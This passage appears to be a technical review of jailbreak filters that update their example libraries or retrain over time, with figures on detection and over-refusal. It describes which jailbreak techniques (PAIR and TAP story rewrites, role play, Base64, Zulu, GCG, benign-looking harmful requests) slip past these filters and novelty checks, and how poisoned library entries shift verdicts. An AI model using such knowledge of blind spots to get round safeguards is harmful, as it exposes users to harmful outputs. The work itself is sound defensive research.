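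The speed of learning depended heavily on the attack. Detection of AIM, DevMode, GPTFuzz and AutoDAN came close to 100% after a few examples. All four rely on templates, often a script that instructs the model to play an unrestricted character. In many cases, only the harmful request changes between prompts. The script makes up most of the text and largely determines the embedding, so a single stored prompt can be close to almost every later one. AutoDAN's prompts vary in wording but repeat the same instruction to play a character in "Developer Mode".

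PAIR and TAP remained much harder to detect, because their repeated rewriting can produce a different story each time. In Chen and colleagues' examples, a PAIR prompt casts the model as an investigative journalist, while a TAP prompt sets up a training exercise for a bomb disposal expert. Adding the journalist prompt to the library does not give it an entry similar to the training exercise. Many of these prompts are the only example of their kind, so the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share stays high even as the library grows.

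This difference may not be visible in the average of 0.800. If nine attacks were equally common, a filter that caught every prompt from seven of them and only a tenth of the prompts from the other two, PAIR and TAP, would also score 0.800. The test stream contained only attacks, so it can't be used to measure false refusals. Choi and colleagues included benign prompts in their streams and found that updates usually increased false refusals.

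The developers also tested the full filter against attacks reworded to avoid matching stored prompts. The comparison with stored prompts still caught most of them, and the strategy check caught most of the rest.

### Misses that never reach the library

The filter can learn from a missed attack only if something detects the miss. The developers measured this on jailbreaks that a separate evaluator judged to have produced harmful answers from ChatGLM3-6B. With its libraries full, the filter missed 13.7% of these prompts before the model answered, and the response check caught 15.9% of the misses. Out of 1,000 such jailbreaks, the filter would miss 137 prompts, the response check would catch about 22 of those, and about 115 would go undetected.

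| Outcome | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Caught before the model answers | 1,000 × (1 − 0.137) | 863 |
| Caught in the reply and added to the library | 137 × 0.159 | 22 |
| Missed by every check and never added | 137 × (1 − 0.159) | 115 |

About five in six of the missed attacks never reach the library. If each miss had the same 15.9% chance of being caught, it would take about 50 missed attacks to collect eight examples, and about 42 of them would have produced harmful answers without anyone noticing. The number of missed attacks could be lower for a template attack, since one stored example may be enough to stop the rest.

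The rate is probably this low, despite the rapid learning in the previous experiment, because the two experiments cover different misses. A filter with an empty library misses even the simplest attacks, and the replies to them may be easy to recognize. Once the libraries are full, the filter has learned those attacks, and the remaining misses are harder for every check to catch.

The average also hides differences between attacks. Suppose the response check catches half the replies to one attack and none of the replies to another. Feedback will soon add enough examples for the filter to catch the first attack, but it will add none of the second. The filter's log will then show fewer corrections, which looks like success, even though the second attack still works. Only an outside check, such as a review of a random sample of passed messages, would reveal the second attack.

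Other self-updating filters have the same limit in different forms. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) starts with an empty library of rules. A classifier labels each message as benign, a known type of attack or "other". After the model answers, a judge scores the reply for harm, and the system writes a new rule only if the judge finds harm and the classifier did not label the message benign.

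The second condition prevents ordinary messages from creating rules, and Hu and Hooi report that false refusals did not increase as the library grew. But it also prevents an attack from creating a rule if it is disguised well enough that the classifier labels it benign, even if the judge detects harm in the reply. For example, if the classifier labeled 30% of successful attacks benign and the judge independently detected half of the harmful replies, only 35% of successful attacks could lead to a rule. One harmful answer would also reach the user before each rule was created, because the judge scores the reply without holding it back.

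*Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps by checking every conversation twice, once with the filter's own specialized rules and once with a general safety check. When only the general check flags a conversation, the system treats it as a gap, generates variations on it and revises the rules. In a trial on 100 conversations, this found eight gaps and raised F1 by 7 points from 86%. The system can't find a gap if both checks miss the threat, and they probably share some blind spots because both run on GPT-4o-mini.

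Retraining doesn't avoid this problem. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes SESG, a small classifier that its developers retrain in rounds. If the classifier used to find gaps misses an attack, that attack never starts a round of retraining.

### Looking for unfamiliar messages

AdaptiveGuard flags a message for training when the message's internal representation is far from those of the training prompts. Nothing has to recognize the message as harmful, so this could reveal an attack that every judge misses. On a test set of 1,050 jailbreaks and 954 familiar prompts, AdaptiveGuard found 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the messages it flagged were jailbreaks.

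That precision depends on having about as many attacks as familiar prompts. The two figures imply that the method flags around 3.5% of familiar prompts. If 1% of 10,000 messages were attacks, it would flag about 96 attacks and 345 other messages, so about one flag in five would be correct. Precision could be lower still on real traffic, because the prompts used to define what is familiar were all shorter than 100 characters, and a long harmless message might look unfamiliar. Someone would still have to label the flagged messages before adding them to a library.

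Operators can also hear about attacks from outside. Peng and colleagues suggest rewarding people who report jailbreaks and running slower reviews of answers the model has already sent. They note that responding after the fact works better for misuse that takes many exchanges than for misuse in which one answer could cause serious harm.

### Updates with the wrong label

Automatic updates can also add bad entries. GuardrailAgent blocked 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. Two of the blocked prompts asked for a simple coding exercise for interns and a one-day itinerary in Rome. They matched library entries that also look harmless, a prompt for a coding tutor and a template for planning a trip. These entries came from a public jailbreak collection, and the filter evidently stored them as attacks without checking each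 one. The developers instead attribute the errors to cautious matching with old jailbreaks.

A stricter threshold would not correct those labels. The actual rate of false refusals could be higher than 1.6%, because the developers asked a chatbot to write legal and harmless requests as the benign prompts, but did not specifically ask for ones that sound dangerous.

Generated examples can go wrong in a similar way. Peng and colleagues print an imitation of Skeleton Key that was supposed to contain a request for a weapon but instead contains a question about how to build an emergency warning device for a community. The entry still shows the trick, so it may help a filter catch later Skeleton Key prompts. But if the filter matches by topic, it could also use the entry to block a genuine question about emergency planning.

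*Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes MAAG, a filter whose library stores a model's internal activations for attacks and benign prompts. MAAG first checks which kind a new message resembles more. One language model then drafts a reply, another reviews it, and the filter uses the outcome to update its library. Detection improved across the first, fifth and tenth rounds of attacks but stayed flat with updates turned off. The paper doesn't make clear whether later rounds repeated earlier prompts, which would make the improvement easier to achieve.

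They also tested the library and the draft reply separately. The table gives detection rates when Llama 2 7B supplied the activations and GPT-4o-mini wrote and reviewed the replies.

| Attack | Library only | Draft reply only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| PAIR | 72% | 57% | 76% |
| DrAttack, which splits up the request | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| Base64 | 0% | 88% | 60% |
| Zulu | 3% | 16% | 19% |

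Leng and colleagues conclude that both parts are indispensable, but adding the library lowers detection of Base64 attacks from 88% to 60% and of DrAttack from 75% to 65%. The library check labels every Base64 attack benign and passes that label to the models that write and review the reply. A wrong match can evidently override what would have been a correct judgment, as irrelevant entries did in Class-RAG.

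Updates could make such an error permanent. MAAG also stores messages it considers benign, so a Base64 attack that passes could be stored as benign and make the next one look safer. The filter first holds new entries in a temporary store and keeps only those it identifies as new attacks or high-quality examples. That choice depends on the same models that may have misjudged the message, so a person would need to check new benign entries as carefully as new attacks.

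## How missing benign examples raise false refusals

Suppose a library's fraud entries include a request for an email that frightens an elderly woman into sending her bank details. A user then asks for an email warning a grandmother about callers who want her bank details. The two requests share a topic and much of their wording, so their cosine similarity might be 0.72. That is above the 0.66 threshold of Alanova and colleagues' filter, so the filter would block the user's request.

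A voting filter can avoid this mistake if its library has a similar harmless request. For example, suppose a filter takes a vote between the two entries nearest the message, weighting each by one over its distance. The fraud entry is at a distance of 0.28, and the nearest benign entry, a request for help with a thank-you letter, is at 0.50. The fraud entry gets 64% of the weight, so the filter blocks the message. If the operator adds another request for a scam warning, at a distance of 0.15, the new entry replaces the thank-you letter request in the vote. The fraud entry's share drops to 35%, and the message passes.

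Adding only attack examples to the library increases false refusals, because each new entry also lies close to some harmless messages and no benign entry offsets it. Detection rises too, so an operator who tests the new library only on attacks will see the improvement but not the additional false refusals.

### Attack descriptions with and without counterparts

Choi and colleagues measured both effects by adding the parts of their filter, MEMBRANE, one at a time. The results below are averages over plain harmful requests and six attacks.

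| What the library holds | HarmBench: stopped | HarmBench: false refusals | AgentHarm: stopped | AgentHarm: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.2% | 4.3% | 63.8% | 14.3% |
| Past prompts with the filter's verdicts | 57.6% | 1.9% | 69.7% | 12.7% |
| Descriptions of attacks | 84.5% | 13.7% | 81.3% | 27.3% |
| The same, with conditions for blocking and allowing | 86.3% | 12.2% | 79.2% | 29.3% |
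| The same, written from harmful prompts and benign counterparts | 86.8% | 3.7% | 77.7% | 13.2% |

A library containing only attack descriptions stops far more attacks than an empty one, but it triples false refusals on HarmBench and nearly doubles them on AgentHarm. Adding conditions for allowing a request barely reduces false refusals if the model writing those conditions has no benign example to work from. When each harmful prompt is paired with a benign counterpart, false refusals fall below the empty-library rates, and detection changes by less than two points. Past prompts also reduce false refusals a little, probably because half of them are benign.

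HarmBench is an easy test of false refusals because the benign prompts used with it don't look very harmful. It has no benign prompts of its own, so Choi and colleagues had a language model write them. Three of the researchers rated how harmful a sample of 100 looked from 1 to 5, and the average was only 1.23.

XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard are harder tests because their harmless prompts look dangerous. With an empty library, MEMBRANE refused 16.0% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 56.9% of those in OR-Bench-Hard. With a full one, it refused 9.1% and 33.5%. It blocked about 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts with or without the library. Even with the library, MEMBRANE refused more of the harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts than Llama Guard 3, which refused 18.7% but blocked fewer of the harmful XSTest prompts (82%).

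### When the library's labels are wrong

Chen and colleagues tested how closely Class-RAG follows its library by swapping the "safe" and "unsafe" labels on every entry. They also removed the explanations, then ran the filter on test prompts from CoPro, the dataset that supplied both the library and the training data.

| Prompts | Correct with the original library | Still correct with reversed labels | Verdict reversed |
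|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 8,181 | 39 | 8,142 |
| Unsafe | 9,076 | 7,961 | 1,115 |

Chen and colleagues report reversal rates of 99.49% for safe prompts and 12.29% for unsafe ones. The safe-prompt rate also includes three prompts that the filter had flagged from the start. They attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training, which they think made the model memorize unsafe content.

The model's training evidently makes up for missing unsafe entries better than it corrects for misleading entries near safe prompts. The model still flagged 88% of unsafe prompts when their closest matches were labeled "safe", so it would probably have flagged most of them with no close match. But this protection may cover only familiar harms, since it did poorly on I2P++ until the library held matching entries.

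Safe prompts had almost no such protection. A Llama model fine-tuned on CoPro without retrieval separates safe and unsafe prompts perfectly, so the prompts contain enough information to tell them apart. Class-RAG's model seems not to use that information when a closely matching retrieved example is labeled unsafe.

The test exaggerates the effect of a missing benign example because Chen and colleagues reversed the labels of safe entries and did not try deleting them. Deleting a safe entry leaves a harmless prompt with more distant safe neighbors, while reversing the label turns its closest match into evidence against it. Still, their result suggests that some false refusals will be hard to fix by adding entries. If the model on its own would classify a harmless request as unsafe, a new entry that labels the request safe may not change the result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Class-RAG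 follows unsafe examples well but "struggles with safe examples".

MEMBRANE has a similar weakness, although its language model has no special training for the task. Choi and colleagues wrote false entries directly into its library, at poisoning rates of up to 20%. Entries that presented harmless requests as attacks raised the false refusal rate from 10.8% to 32.1%. Entries that presented attacks as harmless barely raised the attack success rate, from 2.1% with the clean library to at most 2.5%. Giving unreviewed entries a tenth of the normal weight in the search brought the false refusal rate back to 10.8%.

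### Refusals and detection on AgentHarm

Choi and colleagues report that MEMBRANE refuses 7–14% of AgentHarm's benign tasks, compared with 28–53% for other adaptive memories. Of the two static guards they tested, TrustAgent, which adds written safety principles to an agent's planning, refuses 73–85%, and ShieldAgent, which turns written policies into rules, refuses 52–54%. They give TrustAgent's range as the figure for static guards in general.

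These rates mean little without the detection rates. The table gives averages over the six attacks, calculated from the paper's results for each one.

| Filter | Harmful tasks stopped | Benign tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| MEMBRANE | 70% | 10% |
| AGrail, which updates a safety checklist | 58% | 31% |
| GuardAgent, which stores past interactions | 78% | 53% |
| ShieldAgent | 79% | 53% |
| TrustAgent | 94% | 80% |

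MEMBRANE does better than AGrail on both measures. The other three filters stop more harmful tasks but refuse at least half of the benign ones. MEMBRANE's average covers a wide range across attacks, from 47% for PAP to 99% for FlipAttack.

MEMBRANE has an advantage over the two static guards, ShieldAgent and TrustAgent, because its library comes from other AgentHarm tasks and their benign counterparts. The static guards have no memory for storing such examples.

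The low refusal rate also depends on the language model. With Qwen3-32B in place of Qwen3-8B, MEMBRANE stops 91% of harmful tasks but refuses 42% of benign ones. With three other small models, it refuses 11% to 42% of benign tasks, depending on the model and the attack. An operator who changes the model therefore needs to measure false refusals again, even if the library stays the same.

### Exemptions and retrieval from both sides

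SafeHarbor, a filter for AI agents from Liu and colleagues, bases each exemption on the three stored benign tasks most similar to a harmful one. When they removed the exemptions in a test using Qwen2.5-7B on AgentHarm, refusals of harmful tasks rose from 89.2% to 94.3%, but refusals of benign tasks rose from 9.1% to 25.0%. With 100 tasks of each kind, the exemptions would let through about five more harmful tasks and prevent about 16 refusals of benign ones.

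SafeHarbor also uses its benign examples to save time. A message passes without a language model's review if a small classifier gives it a low risk score and it closely resembles a stored benign task. If the library lacks benign examples on a topic, more harmless messages on that topic go to the language model, which may refuse some of them.

An exemption helps only if the search finds it. SafeHarbor arranges its rules in a tree, with broad risks at the top and specific attack patterns below. When Liu and colleagues replaced the tree with a flat list, the filter refused 37.3% of benign tasks and only 48.9% of harmful ones. They attribute this to irrelevant search results.

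Halloran (2026), in *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describes RAG-Pref, which has no separate judge. It retrieves examples from a benign set and an attack set, then tells the answering model to follow the first and avoid the second. The attacks are requests to agents that contain no suspicious words, such as a polite request to add an access key to a system file. Halloran argues that two sets are more informative than one:

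I(Y; B, A | X) = I(Y; B | X) + I(Y; A | X, B)

Here X is the request, Y the model's response, and B and A the retrieved benign and attack examples. Each term measures how much the examples reduce uncertainty about the response, and the last term is positive whenever the attack examples influence the response. Because the response may be wrong, misleading examples also count as information. For example, reversing the labels in Class-RAG changed more than 9,000 verdicts, all for the worse.

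An earlier version of the work, *MCP Safety Training* (2025), reports results on 171 benign requests. The models accepted nearly all of them in all ten attempts, with or without RAG-Pref. For models that rarely refuse anything, this is weak evidence that RAG-Pref avoids false refusals. One 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, for example, consistently refused only 19.3% of attacks even with RAG-Pref. The result for Llama 3.1 8B is more informative because that model consistently refused 73.4% of attacks and still accepted nearly all the benign requests.

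*MCP Safety Training* also compares RAG-Pref with ordinary retrieval, which leaves out the attack examples. Averaged over the models, consistent refusals of attacks were 11 times as common with RAG-Pref. Both methods kept the benign examples, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of missing them.

### Does pairing only move the threshold?

Benign entries might reduce false refusals simply by making a filter more lenient, as a higher threshold would. A standard model from signal detection theory offers a rough test. It assumes that harmful and benign messages have suspicion scores that follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centers of the curves, in standard deviations, is

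d = z(detection rate) − z(false refusal rate)

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it. Moving the threshold changes both rates but not d. A filter that really distinguishes harmful from benign messages better has a larger d.

Before Choi and colleagues added benign counterparts, MEMBRANE stopped 79.2% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks and refused 29.3% of the benign ones. These rates correspond to z values of 0.81 and −0.54, so d is about 1.36. After the addition, MEMBRANE refused only 13.2% of benign tasks and still stopped 77.7% of harmful ones. If it had reached that false refusal rate just by raising the threshold, it would have stopped only about 60% of harmful tasks. The table gives the same calculation for the other two experiments that add or remove benign examples.

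| Experiment | False refusals without and with the benign side | Harmful stopped without it | Expected with it, if only the threshold moved | Measured with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMBRANE on HarmBench | 12.2%, 3.7% | 86.3% | 68% | 86.8% |
| MEMBRANE on AgentHarm | 29.3%, 13.2% | 79.2% | 60% | 77.7% |
| SafeHarbor on AgentHarm | 25.0%, 9.1% | 94.3% | 82% | 89.2% |

In all three, the filter stopped more harmful messages than would be expected from a change of threshold alone. The exact expected numbers depend on the assumed curves, but MEMBRANE's difference is too large for the choice of curve to matter much. SafeHarbor's difference of seven points is less certain, and part of its improvement probably comes from greater leniency.

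On AgentHarm, the same calculation gives AGrail, GuardAgent, ShieldAgent and TrustAgent a d of about 0.7, although their false refusal rates run from 31% to 80%. They behave almost like one filter at different thresholds. MEMBRANE's d is 1.8, so it separates harmful from benign tasks much better, but its design differs from theirs in many ways besides the paired entries. With Qwen3-32B, its d is about 1.5. The larger model mostly makes the filter stricter and doesn't help it tell harmful tasks from benign ones.

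SafeHarbor's effect on the threshold depends on the model it protects. GPT-4o alone refused 50.0% of benign tasks and 58.0% of harmful ones. With SafeHarbor, it refused 25.0% and 93.2%. Changing the threshold alone could not have improved both rates. Qwen3-32B alone refused 1.1% of benign tasks and 40.8% of harmful ones, and SafeHarbor raised these rates to 17.6% and 94.3%. A stricter threshold alone would have raised refusals of harmful tasks to about 87%, so most of that gain could come from added caution.

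### Learning from reported mistakes

An operator can't write a benign example for every harmless request in advance. Users can help, since someone whose request was wrongly blocked has a reason to complain, while an attacker who gets through does not. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that turns such reports into rules, including some that allow requests. One allows people in confidential jobs to share public information such as event schedules.

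A broad rule can be wrong for some of the cases it covers. Suppose a blocking rule covers 4% of all messages, and 30% of those are harmless. The rule then wrongly blocks 1.2% of all messages, which is the most that a more precise rule could correct. LiSA therefore looks for groups of similar reports with conflicting labels and writes narrower rules for them. In one group, the reports concern telling others that a friend attended a public lecture. The narrower rules record that sharing this was usually acceptable if the event was an interfaith discussion, but not if it involved a fringe group with radical beliefs.

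LiSA also requires evidence before it uses a broad rule. It counts the reports that support the rule and those that contradict it, then calculates a cautious estimate of the rule's accuracy, the 5% point of a Beta distribution. For a rule with s supporting reports and no contradictions, the estimate is

0.05^(1/(s + 1))

The filter uses a broad rule only if its estimate is at least 0.55. This takes five supporting reports, since one gives 0.22, four give 0.549 and five give 0.61. If one report contradicts the rule, it needs about seven supporting reports. So a single mistaken report can't create a broad rule that immediately affects other users. Narrower rules don't have to pass this test, because they are meant to draw attention to a conflict.

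Kim and colleagues tested LiSA in simulated deployments of five or ten days, with 50 or 60 requests a day. Each evening, the filter received the correct labels for all the requests it had misjudged that day. Real users would report only some mistakes, and probably few of the harmful requests that got through. They measured macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for allowing and refusing, on two privacy benchmarks and AgentHarm.

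| Filter | All reports correct | 10% of reports mislabeled | 20% mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Stored cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules only (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

With correct reports, removing the narrower rules lowers LiSA's score to 0.931, while removing the evidence requirement lowers it only to 0.959. So most of LiSA's advantage over broad rules comes from distinguishing between similar cases. Kim and colleagues don't report false refusals separately, so the gain could come from fewer wrongly blocked requests, fewer missed harmful ones, or both. LiSA allows separate evidence thresholds for rules that block requests and rules that allow them, but Kim and colleagues say they have not shown that these thresholds control the balance between the two errors.

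The evidence requirement matters much more when some reports are wrong. With 20% of reports mislabeled, LiSA scores 0.854 without the requirement, below the 0.863 for only storing past cases. Requiring a high share of supporting reports, however few reports there are, raises the score to 0.883, and LiSA's own requirement raises it to 0.917. Under LiSA's requirement, a rule with one supporting report and no contradicting ones still needs more evidence.

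## Evidence from deployed filters and time-ordered traffic

In the experiments so far, researchers chose which attacks to leave out and when to add examples, but on a live service attackers make those choices, and the operator may take weeks to notice. The most detailed public record of such gaps comes from Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company whose guardrail screens messages to its customers' chatbots. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes how the company has updated that guardrail since April 2026 with SESG, a largely automated retraining process.

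SESG retrains a classifier that doesn't search a library when it judges a message. SESG's record is useful evidence of how gaps arise in real traffic and how an operator closes them, but not of how accurately a retrieval-grounded filter would have handled the same messages.

### Six gaps in a production guardrail

Sangfor deployed the first version, a classifier with 1.7 billion parameters, on March 30, 2026. Between April and June, 15 new threats required an update, and the developers give results for six of them. Three are familiar harms in a new form: requests rewritten in classical Chinese, framed as role play or encoded as equations. The other three are worded normally, with nothing that looks like an attack, and involve harms the classifier was not trained on: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice (such as turning on an exhaust fan during a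 gas leak) and help with gambling.

| Threat | F1 at the start | F1 just before its own update | F1 after its own update | False refusals at the start | False refusals after its own update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | Not reported | At most 8.0% |
| Role play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 66.9% | 1.7% |
| Equations | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | Not reported | At most 5.0% |
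| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | Not reported | At most 2.3% |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | Not reported | At most 3.6% |
| Gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 17.8% | 1.5% |

The developers report false refusals for only two threats. For the other four, we can calculate an upper limit on false refusals from the F1 score and the size of the test set. If the test set has H harmful messages, the filter wrongly blocked at most 2H(1/F1 − 1) benign ones, and it reached that limit only if it caught every harmful message. For classical Chinese, H is 1,039 and F1 is 0.9665, so the filter blocked at most 72 of the 898 benign messages.

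The two threats with full results show that a gap can make a filter miss harmful messages or block benign ones. At the start, the classifier caught only 42.6% of harmful gambling messages. It caught 97.4% of harmful role-play messages, but it also blocked two thirds of the benign ones. It had evidently learned to treat role play as a sign of an attack because it lacked benign examples. After the updates, it caught 98.9% of the harmful gambling messages and 97.7% of the harmful role-play ones.

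The middle F1 column shows how well the classifier caught each threat after it had learned other new threats but not that one, so it serves as an unplanned test on withheld attacks. Those other updates accounted for between 4% (territorial claims) and 27% (equations) of the eventual improvement. In the role-play round, extra reinforcement learning raised F1 on every threat already covered but lowered it from 73.2 to 68.7 on the equations, which the classifier had not yet learned.

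After all six rounds, the score on each updated threat was within 0.6 points of its value right after that threat's update, and F1 on six general safety benchmarks had changed by between −0.2 and +3.0 points.

We can't determine from these test sets how common the errors were in live traffic. The developers say the sets consist of harmful messages that the guardrail missed and benign ones that it wrongly flagged, plus some benign cases added by staff. That description can't be complete, since the first version already caught nearly all the harmful role-play messages. Still, a set built largely from errors will make the guardrail's initial performance look worse than it was on ordinary messages.

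A separate check used attacks from published research, with no benign messages. On such a set, F1 overstates the detection rate, which equals F1/(2 − F1). The detection rate rose from 60% to 89% on classical Chinese attacks, from 70% to 94% on role play and from 56% to 86% on symbolic logic. The updates therefore also improved detection of attacks from another source that used the same techniques.

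### How long it takes to close a gap

Each update begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm a threat and supply a description and at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then generate about 4,000 harmful and benign training messages in five hours. Checking and selecting the messages takes three hours, and retraining takes six, bringing the total to 16 hours. Two of the six rounds needed extra reinforcement learning and took 24 hours each. The company's earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

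This is much faster than the days to weeks that Chen and colleagues estimated for retraining when they argued for Class-RAG's editable library. A library would still save time, but perhaps less than that estimate suggests, because an operator who wanted the same confirmed, varied and checked examples would still spend the first ten hours and avoid only the six hours of retraining.

The choice of examples also affects accuracy. SESG keeps every generated message that the current classifier misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, plus a sample of easy ones. When the developers trained on only the difficult messages for gambling, detection dropped from 98.9% to 89.9% and false refusals rose from 1.5% to 8.8%. A library that grows only from a filter's mistakes might become similarly unbalanced, though nobody has repeated this test with retrieval.

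SESG closed 14 of the 15 threats in two months, while the manual process had handled three or four a month. A threat counted as closed when the classifier passed an offline test, with an F1 of at least 95 on that threat and a loss of no more than five points on any earlier one. The classifier failed two rounds on the remaining threat, an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that generate examples are weak in such languages.

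The 16 to 24 hours exclude the time before anyone confirms the threat and the time for release review afterward. The delay before confirmation may matter more than the speed of the update. If an attack succeeds five times a day and goes unnoticed for 30 days, it succeeds 150 times before work on an update begins. Cutting the update from 90 hours to 16 would prevent only about 15 successes.

### A novelty score for unknown harms

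SESG also searches live traffic for harm categories that nobody has yet named. It converts each message x into an embedding, finds the 10 training samples with the most similar embeddings, and averages their distances:

s(x) = (1/10) · Σ (1 − cos(x, x′)), over the 10 nearest training samples x′

If the 10 samples have an average cosine similarity of 0.55 to the message, the score is 0.45. The system sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training samples' scores, which it calculates the same way but with each sample left out of its own search. If that threshold were 0.38, the message would count as novel.

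If ordinary traffic resembled the training data, about 1% of it would also exceed the threshold, or about 1,000 of every 100,000 messages. The system therefore groups the novel messages into clusters and sends a cluster to the security staff only when it contains at least 30 messages. The staff decide whether the cluster shows a new harm, a harmless change in what users ask, or noise. If it shows a new harm, its messages become the examples for the next update.

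A retrieval-grounded filter could calculate this score with almost no extra computation, because it already searches for the nearest entries. Unlike a Good–Turing estimate, the score identifies individual messages for review, but it doesn't estimate how much attack traffic the library fails to cover.

### Gaps that the score misses

Rare attacks may never form a large enough cluster. If one kind of harmful request arrives three times a week, the system needs ten weeks to collect 30 examples, even if it counts every one as novel. By then, all 30 will have reached the filter, and some may have succeeded. Attacks that vary widely, such as the stories PAIR generates, may also split into separate clusters that each stay below 30.

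Harmful requests that are close to benign training data get low scores, however often they arrive, because the score measures distance to the nearest training samples, whether harmful or benign. In one of the developers' gambling examples, a user asks which way of raising bets is more "scientific" in a dice game. If the training data held many harmless questions about dice and probability, with an average similarity of 0.80 to this request, the score would be 0.20.

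False statements may be especially hard to find this way. During a gas leak, the correct advice to open the windows and the dangerous advice to turn on an exhaust fan share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In Ronchetti's tests, embeddings could not separate right answers from wrong ones about the same passage. A training set that contains the correct advice could therefore make the dangerous version look familiar.

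Updates can enlarge this blind spot. For each new harm category, SESG adds benign examples on the same topic to keep false refusals low, then recalculates the threshold so that the category no longer counts as novel. A later attack that uses a new trick on that topic may then look familiar too. Adding benign counterparts to a retrieval library would have the same side effect on any novelty score based on that library.

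The developers don't rely on the score to find new jailbreak techniques, because they consider automatic detection unreliable for these. Staff collect the techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. Even new harm categories are found mainly by customers, such as a bank that noticed gambling requests getting through. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* doesn't report how many of the 15 threats the score found or how many clusters were harmless, so the score's practical value is unknown.

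### Unfamiliar wording as a trigger

AdaptiveGuard, the small classifier from Yang and colleagues, depends more heavily on unfamiliarity because only unfamiliar inputs trigger an update. The researchers developed it with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer assistant receives mostly short questions.

To measure familiarity, AdaptiveGuard compares a prompt's internal representation f(x) with the average representation of safe training prompts and the average of unsafe ones. For each label c, it calculates the Mahalanobis distance:

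d(x, c) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

Here μ_c is the average for that label and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how training prompts vary. A deviation counts more in directions where training prompts vary little. The system triggers an update if the smaller of the two distances exceeds the 99th percentile for the training data.

The design suits attacks that visibly change a request. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues found that Llama Guard caught 72% of plain unsafe prompts, but only 50% after a template attack, 20% after a code attack and 12% after Base64 encoding. Their main test used ten attacks of this kind, including ciphers, prompts in Zulu and long role-play scripts. The high detection rate for unfamiliar prompts in that test therefore applies to conspicuously worded attacks, which arrived in simulated waves rather than live traffic.

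The SESG paper argues that harm in ordinary wording never triggers an update in AdaptiveGuard. In the paper's test of six threats, AdaptiveGuard detected nothing unusual in the territorial claims or the dangerous safety advice, so it never updated on them and its F1 stayed at 18.8 and 70.1, respectively. It flagged 20% to 60% of the examples for the other four threats. Although a competitor ran the test, the result follows from AdaptiveGuard's design, because a prompt that looks familiar can't trigger an update even if the classifier gets it wrong.

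A test on dated online comments gives the objection some independent support. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on earlier comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested it on comments from 2017. A broad measure of change in the text reached 0.078, far below the alarm level of 0.30. But the share of comments attacking people's identities rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the toxic comments that the classifier missed rose from about 6.5% to 7.7% of all comments.

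However, the alarm level was probably too high. When Xin and colleagues moved a classifier to a dataset of deliberately difficult hate speech, the share it missed rose by 13 points, but the broad measure reached only 0.28, which didn't raise an alarm. The more specific measures that did raise an alarm on the dated comments used labels for toxicity or identity attacks, which a live operator would not have until someone had reviewed the comments.

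Reviewing messages that the filter handled without any sign of trouble can reveal harm that novelty scores miss. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production filter for AI agents that is partly reviewed this way. A stronger model judges production messages without seeing the filter's decisions, and reviewers then check the disagreements and a sample of the agreements. That sample can reveal attacks that both models miss.

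### How fast a frozen detector decays

A detector can become less accurate over time even if its operator changes nothing. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this in *JailbreaksOverTime* with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on the first month and tested it on the following nine. The share of jailbreaks the model missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. With the threshold set to block 0.1% of benign prompts, the model caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period and 94.5% in the last month.

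Weekly retraining almost eliminated the decay, raising detection to 99.7%. It worked equally well whether people or the detector itself labeled the new prompts. New jailbreaks were similar enough to old ones that the current detector usually labeled them correctly, and training on them prepared it for slightly different ones the next week.

Self-labeling needed enough initial human labels and frequent updates. When Piet and colleagues gave the detector only one week of human labels and retrained it on its own labels every two months, it caught 95.5% of jailbreaks at a false refusal rate of 0.3%. A detector that was never retrained caught the same share. A detector retrained on human labels every two months caught 99.6%.

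The slow decay partly reflects how the researchers built the dataset. About three quarters of the jailbreaks come from 76 scripts on a jailbreak-sharing website. For each day, the researchers drew ten scripts at random, favoring those with many votes or fast-growing support, and inserted different harmful requests into them. Many later jailbreaks therefore repeat a script from the first month. A retrieval library might also do well on these repeats, but the researchers didn't test one.

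Their detector did much worse on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attacks absent from the dataset. GCG adds an optimized string of characters to a request. Among prompts that produced harmful answers, even the regularly retrained detector caught only 10% of AutoDAN attacks and 14% of GCG attacks. If attacks with a 12% detection rate grew to a fifth of all jailbreaks, overall detection would drop from 99.7% to about 82%. The average rate of decay is therefore a poor predictor of how much detection will drop when a very different attack becomes popular.

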